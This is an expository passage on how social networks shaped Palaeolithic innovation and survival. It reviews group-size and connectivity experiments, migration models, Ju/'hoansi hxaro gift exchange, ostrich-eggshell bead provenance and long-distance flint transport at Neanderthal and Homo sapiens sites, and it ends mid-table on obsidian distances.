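The medicine task was adapted from a laboratory game that followed an earlier experiment on group size. In 2013, the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and colleagues at Montpellier recruited 366 male students and put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched demonstrations of how to make a simple virtual arrowhead and a more complex virtual fishing net, and could then learn from one another over repeated attempts. Larger groups were more likely to improve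 their tools, less likely to let them deteriorate, and more likely to keep making both kinds.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. A larger group has more chances that at least one member will keep making nets, and they calculated that fewer large groups had done so than they would expect.

The original team disagreed in *Derex et al. reply* (2014). They estimated that a person working alone would have had an 80% chance of settling for the arrowhead by the end. If so, both members of a pair would settle for it 64% of the time, but all 16 members of the largest groups would do so only 3% of the time. In the experiment, everyone settled for the arrowhead in eight of the pairs, five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of 16. These counts were close to the predicted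 ones.

The reply is convincing on the statistics, but it narrows the finding. Individuals in larger groups were not significantly more likely to make nets. The larger groups kept the skill because they had more people who might keep it, which is also why numbers matter in the population-size formula. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, from four research teams, in which larger groups did better. They argue that the paper-plane experiment, in which having more people to copy did not help, was a poor test because participants had to watch several makers in random order for 90 seconds each and could not choose to watch the best one.

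### Pairs with occasional visitors

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, kept group size constant and varied who could see whose work. They put 144 students into 24 groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each student had 72 attempts of 25 seconds each, and a higher total score earned more money. As in the later simulation, there were two series of ingredients, and progress beyond A3 and B3 required combining the two series.

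In 12 of the groups, every student saw the results of the other five after each attempt. Each of the other 12 groups was divided into three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, these students saw only their partner's results. After that, one student at a time joined another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own pair for three, until everyone had made one visit.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Pairs with visits |
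|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that discovered both ingredients combined them. The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but on average they produced their best remedy after only 35 attempts. In almost 70% of cases, students adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery. In the fully connected groups, this quick copying led all six people to pursue the same line of remedies.

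Visits did not always help. In three of the five divided groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to follow the same series, so visitors had nothing new to share. In the other two, the pairs had started on different series. After the visits, the less successful pairs dropped their own work and copied the more successful ones, so the group lost the variety it needed.

The result also depends on the kind of problem. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment in which better-connected groups did better at the difficult task of finding the best spot on a map. Players could jump from any point to any other, so a group stuck in a poor place could leave it in one move. In the remedy game, each discovery depends on earlier ones, and going back means accepting low scores for a while. Much technology is like the remedy game. Migliano and Vinicius treat tools with handles, which became widespread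 from about 300,000 years ago, as an early case of people combining separate techniques.

The experiment shows that copying the most successful person is enough to make a well-connected group converge too early, because the two sets of groups differed only in their connections. It can't show how often foragers faced that problem. The students saw an exact score for every remedy and could learn a recipe by clicking on it, whereas a forager might need many trials to find out whether a new poison or glue was better. Derex and Mesoudi note that complex skills usually take several demonstrations and attempts to learn, so a short visit may not be enough to pass them on. They suggest that dense networks may be best for skills that are hard to learn, and sparse ones for skills that are easy to learn and judge. The game also left out the loss of knowledge when people forget a skill or die with it,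 and small isolated groups are the most exposed to such losses. It took about half an hour, and Fernández-López de Pablo, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding hunter–gatherer cultural evolution needs network thinking*, point out that neither experiments nor fieldwork can follow a network over many generations.

Derex and Boyd themselves doubt that the effect operates between neighbouring camps. They think bands that share a language and identity probably meet too often to develop very different technologies, and they expect the benefit to come from contact between different peoples. Evidence from two other foraging societies supports their view. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues interviewed Ache in South America and Hadza in Tanzania about their dealings with adults of the same sex across 62 bands. Two randomly chosen adults had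 a 5% to 29% chance of sharing a given kind of cultural or cooperative activity in a year. Migliano and colleagues' argument requires differences between families and camps to persist despite such contact. This is plausible for family medicines but less so for a hunting weapon that everyone can see in use.

### Other networks and newer models

*Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, by Cantor, Chimento and colleagues, tested whether the structure of forager society also favours invention when compared with other partially connected networks. The study used the medicine task on artificial networks of 64, 144 or 324 people. It arranged the same number of ties in six ways, from random links to a multilevel network modelled on hunter-gatherers, with groups nested inside larger groups. Fully connected networks were again slow, taking on average 65% longer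 than the smallest random networks. But the multilevel network was the slowest of the six in seven of the 11 combinations of population size and number of ties, though the differences between the six were generally small. Networks with strong divisions also hindered the spread of the final medicine and made medicines more likely to die out.

Moser and Smaldino (2023), in *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, also found that sparser networks did better across many arrangements, and that many small cliques did better than a few large ones. Larger populations finished sooner only because more people were trying mixtures at once. The total number of attempts needed was about the same at every size. All the simulated people had identical abilities, yet those in central positions tended to hold the best medicines, and the networks in which the task was solved fastest had the widest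 gaps between their members. An unusually inventive camp in the archaeological record could therefore owe its success to its position in a network.

These simulations support a narrower conclusion than the one Migliano and colleagues draw about *Homo sapiens*. Partially connected networks do better than fully connected ones on this kind of problem, but nesting families within camps has no clear advantage over other sparse arrangements. Neanderthals living in small, scattered groups would also have had sparse networks. Migliano and Vinicius infer from Neanderthal inbreeding that their groups exchanged fewer ideas, and very isolated groups would gain little from one another. But this argument depends on how often Neanderthals had visitors, which we can't learn from the Agta data.

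A 2025 model suggests that the best number of ties also depends on the measure of success. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding ties to a random network always raised the highest level of development that people reached, but steadily reduced the number of different traits they invented. The average benefit to the group was greatest at an intermediate number of ties. A well-connected population might thus have fewer kinds of tools, but more refined ones, than a less connected population.

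Networks may also grow because knowledge has become specialised. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, another model from 2025, starts with 15 unconnected groups whose members can form ties with outsiders. When people had limited memories and learned from each other, at least five times as many ties formed between groups as in the other scenarios. People who can't remember everything have a reason to seek out others with different knowledge. The model assumes that a more varied toolkit in another group attracts partners, so it can't confirm that this happens. But if it does, wide networks in the Upper Palaeolithic could partly result from richer culture.

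### When a stranger brings a toolkit

*Greater than the sum of its parts* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) models contact between peoples with different technologies. In the model, populations occasionally make major inventions. Each leads to a set of related tools, and any two major inventions can also combine to make something new. Tools disappear at random, more often in smaller populations.

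A single migrant can set off a burst of new tools by bringing inventions that can be combined with local ones. If two separate populations have ten major inventions each, each population has 45 possible pairs. If one migrant then brings all ten inventions from the other population, the receiving population has 20 inventions and 190 possible pairs, 100 of which combine a local invention with a foreign one.

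The burst does not last if migrants are rare. The population is no larger than before, so it can't maintain the extra tools, and its toolkit shrinks towards its old size. In a simulation with two populations of 25, when people migrated four times as often, new inventions arrived before the previous gains had disappeared, and the toolkit stayed larger. Gains can also last if one of the new combinations increases the food supply, because the population then grows and produces more inventions and migrants.

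Creanza and colleagues use this to explain why ornaments and other "advanced" objects appear and disappear in Africa before 50,000 years ago: small populations may have had bursts of invention that they could not sustain. That would explain the losses even though genetic estimates had not shown a fall in population. They also suggest that rare contact explains why several traditions in Europe around the time the Neanderthals disappeared, including the Châtelperronian, were distinct but shared some features. Both ideas fit the model, but independent climate shocks could also produce bursts and losses, and nobody has measured the migration rates.

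The size of the bursts depends heavily on generous assumptions. In most of the simulations, migrants know all the major inventions of their home population, and every combination of two major inventions is useful. A real visitor might know how to make a good net but nothing about boats. The model also gives people no reason to abandon one line of invention when a better one arrives, so extra migration does no harm, even if it makes the populations' toolkits nearly identical. In the Montpellier experiment, however, people did abandon their own line. Models that include both the loss of skills and the loss of variety tend to favour intermediate levels of contact between populations, and Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, conclude that intermediate fragmentation is best for accumulating culture.

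### Why distance is not enough

The distance stone or shell travelled from its source reveals little about how often people met, yet archaeologists often treat long-distance finds as a sign of networks that promoted invention. Migliano and colleagues cite links between African sites up to 160 km apart as evidence that early *Homo sapiens* already had a multilevel society. But stone could travel equally far whether people visited once in a generation or several times a year. In Creanza and colleagues' model, rare visits might cause a brief burst of new tools and frequent visits a lasting increase, while in the remedy game very frequent contact could stop people from exploring alternatives. Neighbours can also exchange stone without teaching each other anything.

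Better evidence would come from two regions with different toolkits, signs of contact between them, and then a new tool that combined techniques from both. Derex and Boyd propose another test, which compares two populations of equal size. The one with more markers of group identity should have the more complex culture, because its groups have stayed distinct. The most visible markers in the Palaeolithic are beads and other ornaments. Archaeologists usually count these as part of a complex culture too, so they would have to leave ornaments out of the measure of complexity to keep the test from being partly circular.

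## Ju/'hoansi gift partnerships and exchange as insurance

Some recent foragers gave beads to people they could stay with when food ran out. The best-known case is hxaro, a system of delayed gift exchange among the Ju/'hoansi (!Kung) of the Kalahari, in northeastern Namibia and northwestern Botswana. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded it in the 1970s at /Kae/kae in Botswana, where people still lived largely by hunting and gathering. If *Homo sapiens* in Ice Age Europe had partnerships of this kind and Neanderthals did not, bad years would have been more dangerous for Neanderthals, even with the same tools.

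### How hxaro worked

Wiessner interviewed 59 adults about their partners and asked people to bring out everything they owned and say who had given it to them. *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks* (Wiessner and Huang 2022) reports that in 1974 the average person had 15 partners, who lived between 2 and 200 km away, and spent 4.4 months of the year living with them. Villagers owned only about 21 things each, and 69% of possessions were hxaro gifts. Roughly two-thirds of the gifts in the inventory had come from another village.

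Partners gave each other beads, arrows and clothing, but not food. The return gift could come much later and be worth more or less than the original. Continuing to give mattered more than the timing or value of any gift, because it showed each partner that the other still accepted the obligation. Most partnerships began between blood relatives, but people passed them on to their children, so partners became more distantly related with each generation. People also kept up partnerships that brought them little, "because useless people often have good children", as one person explained.

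In *Making connections*, Mitchell, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that hxaro partners tended to live where resources were rich and complemented those at home. Parents also used hxaro to look for spouses for their children, so exchange partners and marriage partners came from much the same places.

When wild food failed, the families in a camp dispersed. Each went to live with gift partners of the husband or the wife, and hunted and gathered there to add to the hosts' food supply. Few camps could have supported a large party for long, so it helped that families could go to different camps. The gifts gave people access to other land, so nobody had to carry food over long distances.

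Hxaro later collapsed. By 1997, people had half as many partners as in 1974, and by 2018 few knew anything about hxaro except from stories. The share of gifts that came from distant relatives or non-relatives fell from 23% to 1%. Wiessner and Huang explain that most families had settled in permanent villages, where the wild food nearby soon runs out. Visitors could no longer contribute much, and their hosts were reluctant to share food they had paid for. If Palaeolithic visitors also had to contribute food, partners could take in a hungry family only where there was enough game for the visitors to hunt.

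### Why a distant partner is better insurance

Neighbours can usually help when a hunter is ill or unlucky, but a drought affects them too. According to *Distinguishing Intergroup and Long-Distance Relationships*, the farther apart two people live, the less correlated their shortfalls generally are, so distant partners can help when a whole community runs short.

Let *p* be the chance that food fails in an area in a given year. Let ρ be the correlation between failures in two areas, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the areas always fail together. The chance that both fail in the same year is

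P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If food fails in each area one year in five, *p* is 0.2 and the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A family can expect 20 bad years in a century, and the table shows how many of those years one partner could help with.

| Partner | Correlation with home | Both areas fail | Bad years per century when the partner has food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 0.8 | 16.8% | 3.2 |
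| Farther away | 0.4 | 10.4% | 9.6 |
| Distant | 0 | 4% | 16 |

The distant partner can help five times as often as the nearby one. Adding more nearby partners makes little difference. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 because the same weather decides the outcome for the whole district in four years out of five, and each area's outcome is independent in the other years. Even with 15 nearby partners, all the areas would still fail together in 16% of years. Two distant partners whose areas fail independently would reduce that to 0.8%.

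By this calculation, people need fewer than 15 partners to find one with food, but partners die, move away or already have guests. The calculation also assumes that anyone with food will share it, and it leaves out how many people need help at once. If a fifth of all areas fail, there are four areas with food for each one without, but if four-fifths fail, that ratio is reversed. Exchange therefore protects people least in the worst years, and a cold phase that affected much of Europe could have overwhelmed even a good network. Researchers can explore this by simulating which regional populations survived, but they can't settle it with the Kalahari evidence.

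Some evidence suggests that people value outsiders for this kind of reason. Pisor and Gurven (2016), in *Risk buffering and resource access shape valuation of out-group strangers*, combined surveys with experiments in three farming populations in Bolivia. People who believed they had less access to resources from outside their area were more generous to strangers from other groups, but not to strangers from their own. Objective measures of access showed no such effect.

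Exchange may also work unusually well as insurance in the Kalahari. Wiessner and Huang note that many foragers mark supportive relationships with gifts, but think hxaro may have been more structured than most of these systems because resources varied so much across the region. Where conditions were more uniform, people would have had less reason to maintain distant partnerships.

### What the partnerships cost

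The Ju/'hoansi spent more than a third of the year living with partners. They also had to make or obtain gifts, carry them, and take their turn as hosts. With one independent partner in the example above, a family would receive help in 16% of years and give it in another 16%. Exchange does not increase the total amount of food, but people gain from it because a meal is worth more to a starving family than to a well-fed one.

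Wide networks can also weaken cooperation at home. Wiessner and Huang point out that hxaro made individuals secure and let them move to where the food was, but did not build stable, cooperative communities. *Long-distance social relationships can both undercut and promote local natural resource management* addresses the related problem that people who can live elsewhere in a bad year may have less reason to protect the resources near their own camp.

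Visits between exchange partners can also spread infections, though Wiessner and Huang do not discuss disease. A guest who stays for months has many chances to infect the hosts, and a single guest can carry a disease between groups that otherwise never meet. Families would often have travelled when they were already short of food, and hunger makes infections more dangerous. Isolated groups would have escaped some epidemics, so better connections also had a disadvantage for *Homo sapiens*.

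### Tracing ostrich-eggshell beads

The Ju/'hoansi preferred to give arrows and ostrich-eggshell beads, and the word *hxaro* also means ostrich-eggshell beadwork. Eggshell beads survive well in the ground, and people in Africa have been making them for about 50,000 years, so archaeologists have used them to look for older exchange networks.

Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Ostrich eggshell bead strontium isotopes reveal persistent macroscale social networking*, studied beads from Sehonghong and Melikane, two rock shelters in the highlands of Lesotho. Ostriches did not live in these mountains, and there is no sign that people made the beads there. All 529 beads from one excavation at Sehonghong were finished or nearly finished.

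The method uses the ratio of two forms of strontium, which differs between types of bedrock. Plants take up strontium from the soil, ostriches eat the plants, and the ratio remains the same in the eggshell. Stewart and colleagues compared the ratios in 27 beads with those of the region's rocks. None of the beads was local; most had travelled at least 109 to 164 km, and three had travelled more than 325 km. These are minimum distances, because the method identifies a type of rock and not a particular place.

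Stewart and colleagues argue that the beads came from people beyond the maximal band, in the drier interior of southern Africa. Partners in such a different environment would probably have had their bad years at different times. But the beads may have arrived by down-the-line exchange, passing from partner to partner as hxaro gifts did. Since nobody at /Kae/kae had a partner more than 200 km away, a gift that moved 325 km would have needed at least two exchanges. Its final owner might never have met its maker, let alone been able to stay with them in a drought. Stone that travelled far across glacial Iberia may also have passed through several hands.

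Stewart and colleagues trace the practice back more than 33,000 years, but this date rests on very little evidence. Mitchell and colleagues, who include Stewart, list only one bead of about that age from Sehonghong, and all the beads from Melikane are less than 3,300 years old. The team plans to test more beads, including some from the coldest part of the last ice age. For now, the results show that beads reached the highlands from far away at several widely separated times, but not that a single network lasted throughout.

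The anthropologist Hill, quoted in Science News' *An ancient social safety net in Africa was built on beads*, suspects that gift exchange began long before 33,000 years ago. Hill thinks it encourages cooperation between groups in both stable and unstable climates. If so, even firm evidence that people exchanged gifts would not show that they did so mainly as insurance.

### A network from Kenya to South Africa?

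In *Ostrich eggshell beads reveal 50,000-year-old social network in Africa*, Miller and Wang (2022) claim a much larger network. They compiled measurements of 1,516 beads from 31 sites in eastern and southern Africa, reasoning that people in contact tend to make beads of similar sizes. Between 50,000 and 33,000 years ago, beads in the two regions were nearly the same size. Southern beads from that period averaged 6.7 mm across, and eastern beads averaged 6.9 mm over the whole 50,000 years. Miller and Wang infer that bead-making spread south through a network about 3,000 km long.

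The network then appears to have broken down. Miller and Wang found almost no beads from southern Africa dated between 33,000 and 19,000 years ago, and when beads became common again they were smaller, averaging 4.5 mm. Larger beads returned only after herders arrived about 2,000 years ago. Miller and Wang suggest that eastern Africa became drier while repeated floods along the Zambezi River made it harder to travel between the regions.

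Their evidence for the early connection is 39 beads. Only 14 are from southern Africa, 12 of them from Border Cave in South Africa. The test found no significant difference between the regions, but it could easily have missed one with so few beads. Mitchell and colleagues would exclude two of the southern beads as unfinished and a third because it came from disturbed sediment, which leaves 11 for an area of more than 2.5 million square kilometres and a period of at least 10,000 years.

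Mitchell and colleagues also point out that excavators may have lost the smallest beads. At Sehonghong, a team using a 5 mm sieve found 43 beads, while a later team with finer sieves found 529 in a trench of similar volume 2 metres away. Excavators at Border Cave used a 3 mm sieve, which can let through beads less than 4.5 mm across. Losing small beads could have made the early southern beads seem larger, and so more like eastern ones, than they were.

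Differences in sieve mesh are less likely to explain the later difference in bead size. Excavators used a finer mesh at Mumba in Tanzania than at Nelson Bay Cave in South Africa, yet the Mumba beads are larger on average, at 6.2 mm against 4.4 mm. People in the two regions probably did make beads of different sizes after 19,000 years ago. But this can't show that a network broke down unless one existed before, and 11 or 14 beads are too few to establish that one did.

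Beads may not have disappeared from southern Africa either. Mitchell and colleagues count between 9 and 24 beads from the supposed gap, about as many as Miller and Wang have from the period before it. Hatton, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Ostrich eggshell beads from Ga-Mohana Hill North Rockshelter, southern Kalahari*, reviewed sites from 29,000 to 12,000 years ago and also found that people used beads across southern Africa, with some differences in bead size. Mitchell and colleagues also do not believe that floods could have kept people from crossing the Zambezi for more than 10,000 years.

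### Why similar beads need not mean similar obligations

Beads of the same size do not always indicate contact. Mitchell and colleagues compare the East African beads with some from Shuidonggou in northern China, made about 31,000 years ago. The two sets are almost identical in size, but nobody proposes a network more than 10,000 km long to explain the similarity. A small shell disc can only be made in a limited number of practical sizes, and people can arrive at the same one independently.

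Even people who exchanged beads may not have owed each other food or shelter. Vanhaeren and d'Errico (2011), in *L'émergence du corps paré*, identify at least fourteen social functions of ornaments in traditional societies, including courtship, protection from harm, and marking age or rank. Among the Turkana of Kenya, for example, girls wore aprons edged with ostrich-eggshell beads, and the aprons became longer as the girls approached the age of marriage. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* describes the kula ring of Melanesia, in which people ceremonially exchange prized objects such as necklaces of shell discs. Kula and hxaro could both leave small discs far from where they were made, although the partners' duties to each other may have been quite different.

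People in highland Lesotho may also have valued the beads because they believed ostriches had supernatural power. Many southern African foragers held this belief, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that ostrich eggshell was especially desirable where people had never seen the bird. Someone could have wanted a bead for that reason without expecting its giver to take them in. Formal gift exchange like hxaro was not universal even among the Bushman (San) peoples of southern Africa. Hatton and colleagues add that nearly all the comparisons come from a few modern groups, mostly from the Kalahari and long influenced by their neighbours.

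Vanhaeren and d'Errico think that the earliest African ornaments served mainly to maintain exchange networks, but that people in Upper Palaeolithic Eurasia wore ornaments more to mark individual, social and ethnic identity. This weakens the comparison with hxaro in the region where *Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals. The two uses can overlap, since people may exchange objects that also show who they are, but a bead from a European site is not enough evidence of an insurance partnership.

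### Visits that kept information moving

The archaeologist Robert Whallon argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers made many journeys with no direct economic purpose. They visited other bands and gave gifts partly to maintain relationships and share information. As a result, when conditions at home became bad, they knew whom to turn to and where food was likely to be.

In the example of independent areas, a family that leaves home without news and picks a partner at random has a one-in-five chance of arriving where food has also failed. A family with recent news from several partners can nearly always avoid this. Someone who shares information also loses little by it, at least when there is enough food to go round, whereas a host who shares a purchased meal loses as much as the guest gains. Ju/'hoansi hxaro partners passed on news about people and resources, and stories kept their relationships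 vivid when they had not met for months or years.

Whallon's argument gives archaeologists a reason to study objects that travelled far but had no practical use. People might have collected good flint on a hunting trip, but a shell from a distant place is harder to explain without a social motive. Still, they might have liked the shell for its own sake. The news people exchanged on visits also leaves no archaeological trace.

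### The Southern Caucasus

Malinsky-Buller, Karampaglidis and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating population dynamics in the Southern Caucasus*, used Whallon's model to consider how large an area a population needed to remain viable. They compared its predictions with sites in southwest Asia and combined this with evidence about the environment and the dates of occupation. The research, summarised in Steigman's *What made prehistoric communities resilient?* (2026), covers present-day Armenia, Georgia and the surrounding area from 57,000 to 27,000 years ago.

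Populations in the region were small and scattered, but Steigman reports that people routinely travelled 40 to 200 km, farther than traditional settlement models predict. The evidence comes from stone tools, some made of obsidian, a volcanic glass. Similar toolmaking techniques across the region also suggest that groups shared knowledge. Malinsky-Buller told Steigman that these connections "may have been just as important as environmental adaptation" for surviving periods of change.

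The distances are similar to those between hxaro partners, but neither stone found far from its source nor similar tools can show that anyone depended on distant hosts in a bad year. *Climatic variability in the Armenian Highlands* concludes that the makers of late Middle Palaeolithic tools in the Caucasus coped well with difficult environments. Rapid climate change alone is therefore unlikely to have determined what happened to the region's populations, which leaves room for social explanations.

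Neither Steigman nor Malinsky-Buller and colleagues, in their summary, say which species maintained these connections. The period covers roughly the last 17,000 years of the Neanderthals and the 13,000 years after they disappeared. *Homo sapiens* presumably occupied the later sites, but archaeologists cannot tell from the tools who occupied the earlier ones, because both Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* made Middle Palaeolithic tools in southwest Asia. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the whole record as evidence of *Homo sapiens* networks.

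Malinsky-Buller and colleagues suggest that similar social and demographic processes shaped both the Middle Palaeolithic and the transition to the Upper Palaeolithic across southwest Asia. Steigman describes a gradual change in which different cultural traditions coexisted for thousands of years. If Neanderthals had some of the earlier long-distance contacts, such contacts alone cannot explain why only *Homo sapiens* survived. Human bones or DNA from the layers containing obsidian from distant sources would help show who lived there.

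## Stone carried from afar at Champ Grand and Peña Capón

Few Neanderthal sites contain ornaments, but nearly all contain stone tools, so stone allows a fairer comparison with *Homo sapiens* than beads do. At Champ Grand, a Neanderthal site in the Loire valley of central France, some of the flint came from about 240 km away. At Peña Capón, a rock shelter in central Spain that *Homo sapiens* used around 25,000 years ago, five pieces came from France, about 600 km away or more. These distances suggest that *Homo sapiens* had a much wider network, but the French stone at Peña Capón is a small sample and dates from some 15,000 years after the last Neanderthals.

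### Matching a stone to an outcrop

Flint and other kinds of chert form inside sediments, mostly limestone, and keep traces of the sea or lake where the sediment settled. Analysts compare the stone's colour, grain and tiny fossils, first by eye and then under a microscope. In *Neanderthal mobility over very long distances*, Herrero-Alonso, Maíllo-Fernández and colleagues (2025) used this method to trace seven pieces of flint from El Castillo, a cave in northern Spain, to Tercis, in southwestern France. They identified the source from the flint's globigerinids, a kind of spherical plankton absent from every other known marine formation in the region.

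Stone can vary a lot within one outcrop and look the same in different outcrops, so some teams also test its chemistry. A laser vaporises a tiny amount of the stone, and a mass spectrometer measures the elements in the vapour. Obsidian is easier to trace than flint because each volcanic source usually has its own composition. With either stone, an analyst can match an artefact only to outcrops that somebody has sampled, so the best match will be wrong if the true source is missing from the reference collection.

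People also collected stone away from where it formed, because rivers and waves carry nodules to gravel beds and beaches. Langlais, Piboule and Raynal describe newer methods that identify both where a flint formed and where someone collected it. At El Castillo, four of the Tercis pieces still had some of their outer surface, and on three of them it was worn and rounded, which suggests that people gathered them from a river or beach. Herrero-Alonso and colleagues think this makes little difference to distances in northern Spain, where nodules did not travel far from the outcrops. It could matter more along a large river.

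Archaeologists often sort stone sources into zones instead of giving distances. For the Neanderthals of southwestern France, Geneste called stone local if it came from within 5 km, intermediate up to 20 km and distant beyond that. Local stone typically appears at every stage of toolmaking, from raw block to discarded tool, while distant stone arrives as finished tools, often well used. *Mobility of Paleolithic Populations* (Vaissié 2021) reports no such agreement for the Upper Palaeolithic, where the limit for "local" ranges from 7 to 40 km. A flint from 30 km away might therefore count as distant at a Neanderthal site and local at a later one, so comparing the actual distances is safer.

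### One traveller, a seasonal round or a chain of neighbours

Someone may have gone to a distant outcrop specifically to get stone, or a band may have collected it while following game from one seasonal camp to the next. Neighbours may have passed the stone along, or a person who moved away to marry might have taken a good tool with them. People also reused pieces that earlier groups had left behind, in which case the total distance might combine journeys made centuries apart.

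Villa and Roebroeks consider it almost impossible to tell direct travel from exchange. In down-the-line exchange, the amount of a given stone should fall with distance from its source, because each group keeps some and passes on the rest. But travellers who use up their supply on the way leave much the same pattern. Worn tools and sharpening flakes at a site, without waste from the early stages of manufacture, show that the stone arrived already worked, but not how many people had owned it.

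Strontium measurements of teeth in *Rocks, teeth, and tools* suggest that three Neanderthals from Payre, in the Rhône valley, could have grown up near the site. Teeth form in childhood, so they can't show how far someone travelled as an adult. The paper leaves open whether the distant flint at Payre came through exchange or from Neanderthals who ranged widely over the plateaus beside the river.

Researchers have explained similar finds differently. At Mezmaiskaya Cave in the northwestern Caucasus, small pieces of obsidian from about 250 km away make up 0.1% of the artefacts. *Archaeological evidence for two culture diverse Neanderthal populations in the North Caucasus* treats them as a sign that these Neanderthals were unusually mobile. At El Castillo, Herrero-Alonso and colleagues think that stone from more than 100 km away probably came through contact between groups, and they compare it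 with the gift exchange of the Ju/'hoansi. They argue that people could have collected stone from within 30 km on their usual rounds, but that sources beyond 100 km seem too far away. Separate evidence from red deer bones and isotopes indicates that the cave's Neanderthals hunted close by, which makes regular trips to France less likely. But the bones show only what people ate while staying there, and a newcomer could have arrived with French flint and then eaten local deer. Herrero-Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that with so few distant pieces they can do little more than conjecture.

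They also give the distance from El Castillo to Tercis as 427 km, which would be by far the longest Neanderthal transfer in western Europe. This appears to be the length of a modelled walking route along the coast. The straight-line distance is about 235 km. The "social territory" they propose for these Neanderthals is more than 600 km long, but a little under 400 km in a straight line. Most other studies report straight-line distances, and by that measure the distance at El Castillo is about the same as at Champ Grand.

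### Typical distances in the two periods

The archaeologist Jehanne Féblot-Augustins compiled records of transported stone from across Palaeolithic Europe in the 1990s and studied the Upper Palaeolithic again in 2009. At the time of her first survey, the longest transfers known for Neanderthals in western Europe were about 80 to 100 km. The longest she accepted for the Upper Palaeolithic were about 300 km. These very long transfers nearly always involved a single finished piece, often of a striking material such as obsidian or white-spotted flint. She thought they could reflect down-the-line exchange.

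Later work has changed the maximum distances more than the typical ones. Herrero-Alonso and colleagues report that Neanderthals generally used stone from within 50 km of a site, and most of it from much closer. The exceptions they list include about 200 km at a site in Italy and 300 km at Mezmaiskaya, though the study of the North Caucasus gives 250 km for Mezmaiskaya. Upper Palaeolithic people also relied mainly on nearby stone. Sánchez de la Torre, Mangado and colleagues (2026), in *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe*, note that most studies find that stone came from local or regional sources, and that transfers of more than 200 to 300 km are rare, especially in western Europe.

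The amount of stone that people moved differs more clearly between the two periods. Moravia, in Czechia, has only poor flint. People brought stone there across the Carpathians in both periods, but they brought only a few finished pieces before the Upper Palaeolithic and large quantities during it. Féblot-Augustins described a similar change in the Auvergne in central France, another region without good flint.

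### The Loire Neanderthals

Champ Grand is near the Auvergne, where the Loire leaves the uplands of the Massif Central for the plains of the Paris Basin. Excavations between 1968 and 1983 produced a very large collection of Mousterian tools, the most common kind at Neanderthal sites in Europe. Slimak and Giraud (2007), in *Circulations sur plusieurs centaines de kilomètres durant le Paléolithique moyen*, found that more than 99% of the stone came from nearby. The most common type of stone came from about 15 km away, across the river.

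The other 568 pieces belong to ten types of flint. Most of these types came from the north, including some from around Selles-sur-Cher and Valençay, 240 km away. Two came from the south, from near the Rhône, 160 and 180 km away. Slimak and Giraud also mention flint from more than 250 km away, but 240 km is the longest distance they give for any particular source. They estimate that people would have had to walk over 400 km to follow the valleys and avoid the mountains.

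People must have carried the flint to Champ Grand, because the river can't have brought it. The Loire flows north there, from the site towards the northern sources, and the southern sources are in the Rhône basin.

Identifying the exact sources is harder. Slimak and Giraud worked mainly by eye and microscope, and their few chemical measurements added little. They found no source for one of the ten types, marked another as uncertain, and admit that similar types are difficult to tell apart on small flakes. The fossils in several of the northern types are better evidence. They come from Late Cretaceous chalk, which occurs in the Paris Basin but is not known in the Massif Central, and the nearest such chalk is 180 to 200 km from the site. It is therefore fairly certain that Neanderthals carried flint at least 180 km, and somewhat less certain that they carried it 240 km.

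People also brought less stone with them than the count of 568 pieces suggests. The count includes 347 retouching flakes, the small chips that come off when someone reshapes or sharpens an edge, and a single tool can produce many of these. There are only 44 tools or tool fragments and ten cores (the blocks from which toolmakers strike flakes), along with 148 ordinary flakes. The cores were nearly used up, and the last flakes struck from them were 1 to 2 cm long. All the imported stone could have come from several dozen objects. Slimak and Giraud do not report how many pieces came from each source, so the number that travelled 240 km is unknown.

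The most common imported tool was the *limace* ("slug"), a thick, narrow piece with more or less pointed ends. Its owner could scrape with its edges and strike small, sharp flakes from its underside. Many of these flakes show signs of use. Slimak and Giraud argue that people shaped these tools from the start to serve both purposes on a long journey. This is good evidence of planning, but it fits people carrying their own equipment at least as well as it fits exchange, since a traveller far from good flint would want a tool that was also a reserve of stone.

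Slimak and Giraud go further and conclude that objects moving so far imply structured networks between groups, whether people carried them directly or exchanged them. But a group that carried the flint itself need not have dealt with any other group. The better argument for contact is that the flint came from two opposite directions. The farthest northern and southern sources are about 400 km apart, a very long way for a single band to cover regularly. However, people could have come from the north on one visit and from the south on another, and the excavators may not have been able to tell the remains of the two visits apart.

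Two later sites nearby provide an unusually good comparison because their occupants used the same kinds of northern flint. At La Vigne Brun, a Gravettian camp, and at Rocher de la Caille, from the Magdalenian, a tradition that followed the Solutrean, most of the tools were made of the Cretaceous flint, and people used the nearby Jurassic stone only to supplement it. The flint came from the same distances as at Champ Grand, but the proportions were reversed. Slimak and Giraud attribute the change to technique rather than territory. Upper Palaeolithic toolmakers relied heavily on long, regular blades, which are easier to make from large nodules of fine flint, so they had a practical reason to bring in more of it even without wider contacts.

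### Obsidian and the size of tribes

Pearce and Moutsiou (2014), in *Using obsidian transfer distances to explore social network maintenance in late Pleistocene hunter-gatherers*, tried to estimate the size of whole societies from how far obsidian travelled. Recent hunter-gatherers live in groups within groups, from the family up to a tribe of about 1,500 people who share a language, and each level occupies a larger area than the one below it. Pearce and Moutsiou compared the longest known obsidian transfers with these areas and interpreted the level that matched most closely as the largest group within which people could stay in touch.

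| Population | Longest obsidian transfer |
|---|---|
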